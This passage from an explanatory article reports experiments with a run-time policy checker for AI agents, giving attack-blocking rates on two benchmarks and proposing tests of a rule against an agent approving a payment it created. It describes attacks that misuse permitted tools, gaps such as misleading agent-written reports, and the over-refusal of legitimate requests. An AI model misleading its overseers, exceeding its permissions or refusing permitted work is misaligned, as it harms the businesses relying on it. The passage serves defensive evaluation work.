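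Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, which has 97 mostly short tasks, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones. They compared it with a list of the tools allowed for each task. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by a list of allowed tools | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
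|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on each of four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Toolathlon result is more relevant to P-17 because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. A1 needs `approve_payment` for P-18, so a list of allowed tools can't stop it from approving P-17. Sapien still failed to block about a third of the attacks. Most of these did harm through the meaning of a text, such as a misleading report written by the agent. Fixed code can't judge meaning, but that limit doesn't affect a check that only compares two names.

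Depending on the model, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. Most of the extra time went on writing the policy, while checks by fixed code took less than a millisecond per step. A rule against self-approval is the same for every task, so a company could write it once, and only the checks would add time to each task.

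### From prototypes to products

The speed of Sapien's checks and the results of Redpanda's experiment make it hard to argue that run-time checks on agents are impractical, but they don't show that a particular product performs those checks correctly. Sapien's tests don show how quickly AgentCore records a response or which session ID a customer's application sends, and A1's approval of P-17 can depend on either. Redpanda's results don't apply even to its own production system, which runs different code with more features and connects to real business systems.

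The three experiments therefore don't change any product's grade. Millstone and colleagues compared their prototype with AgentCore by reading Amazon's documentation, and Surapani and colleagues rated Bedrock Agents the same way. None of these studies tested a conflict-of-duty rule on a commercial product, though other researchers may have.

A useful one need not be large. For AgentCore, a tester would need an account, an imitation payment system and the three agents A1, A2 and B1. The tester could run the four tests and then repeat them under less favourable conditions:

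- A1 asks to approve P-17 immediately after creating it, and again after delays of one, two and five seconds.
- The connection fails before the gateway receives the payment number.
- An administrator changes a policy between the creation and the approval.
- The application starts a new session after an error.

The tester should also count how often the product refuses legitimate requests, such as A1's approval of P-18. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always leave out this figure, even though a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. They propose five scenarios for future benchmarks, on subjects such as delegation and withdrawn permission, but none of them tests whether a record's creator can also approve it.
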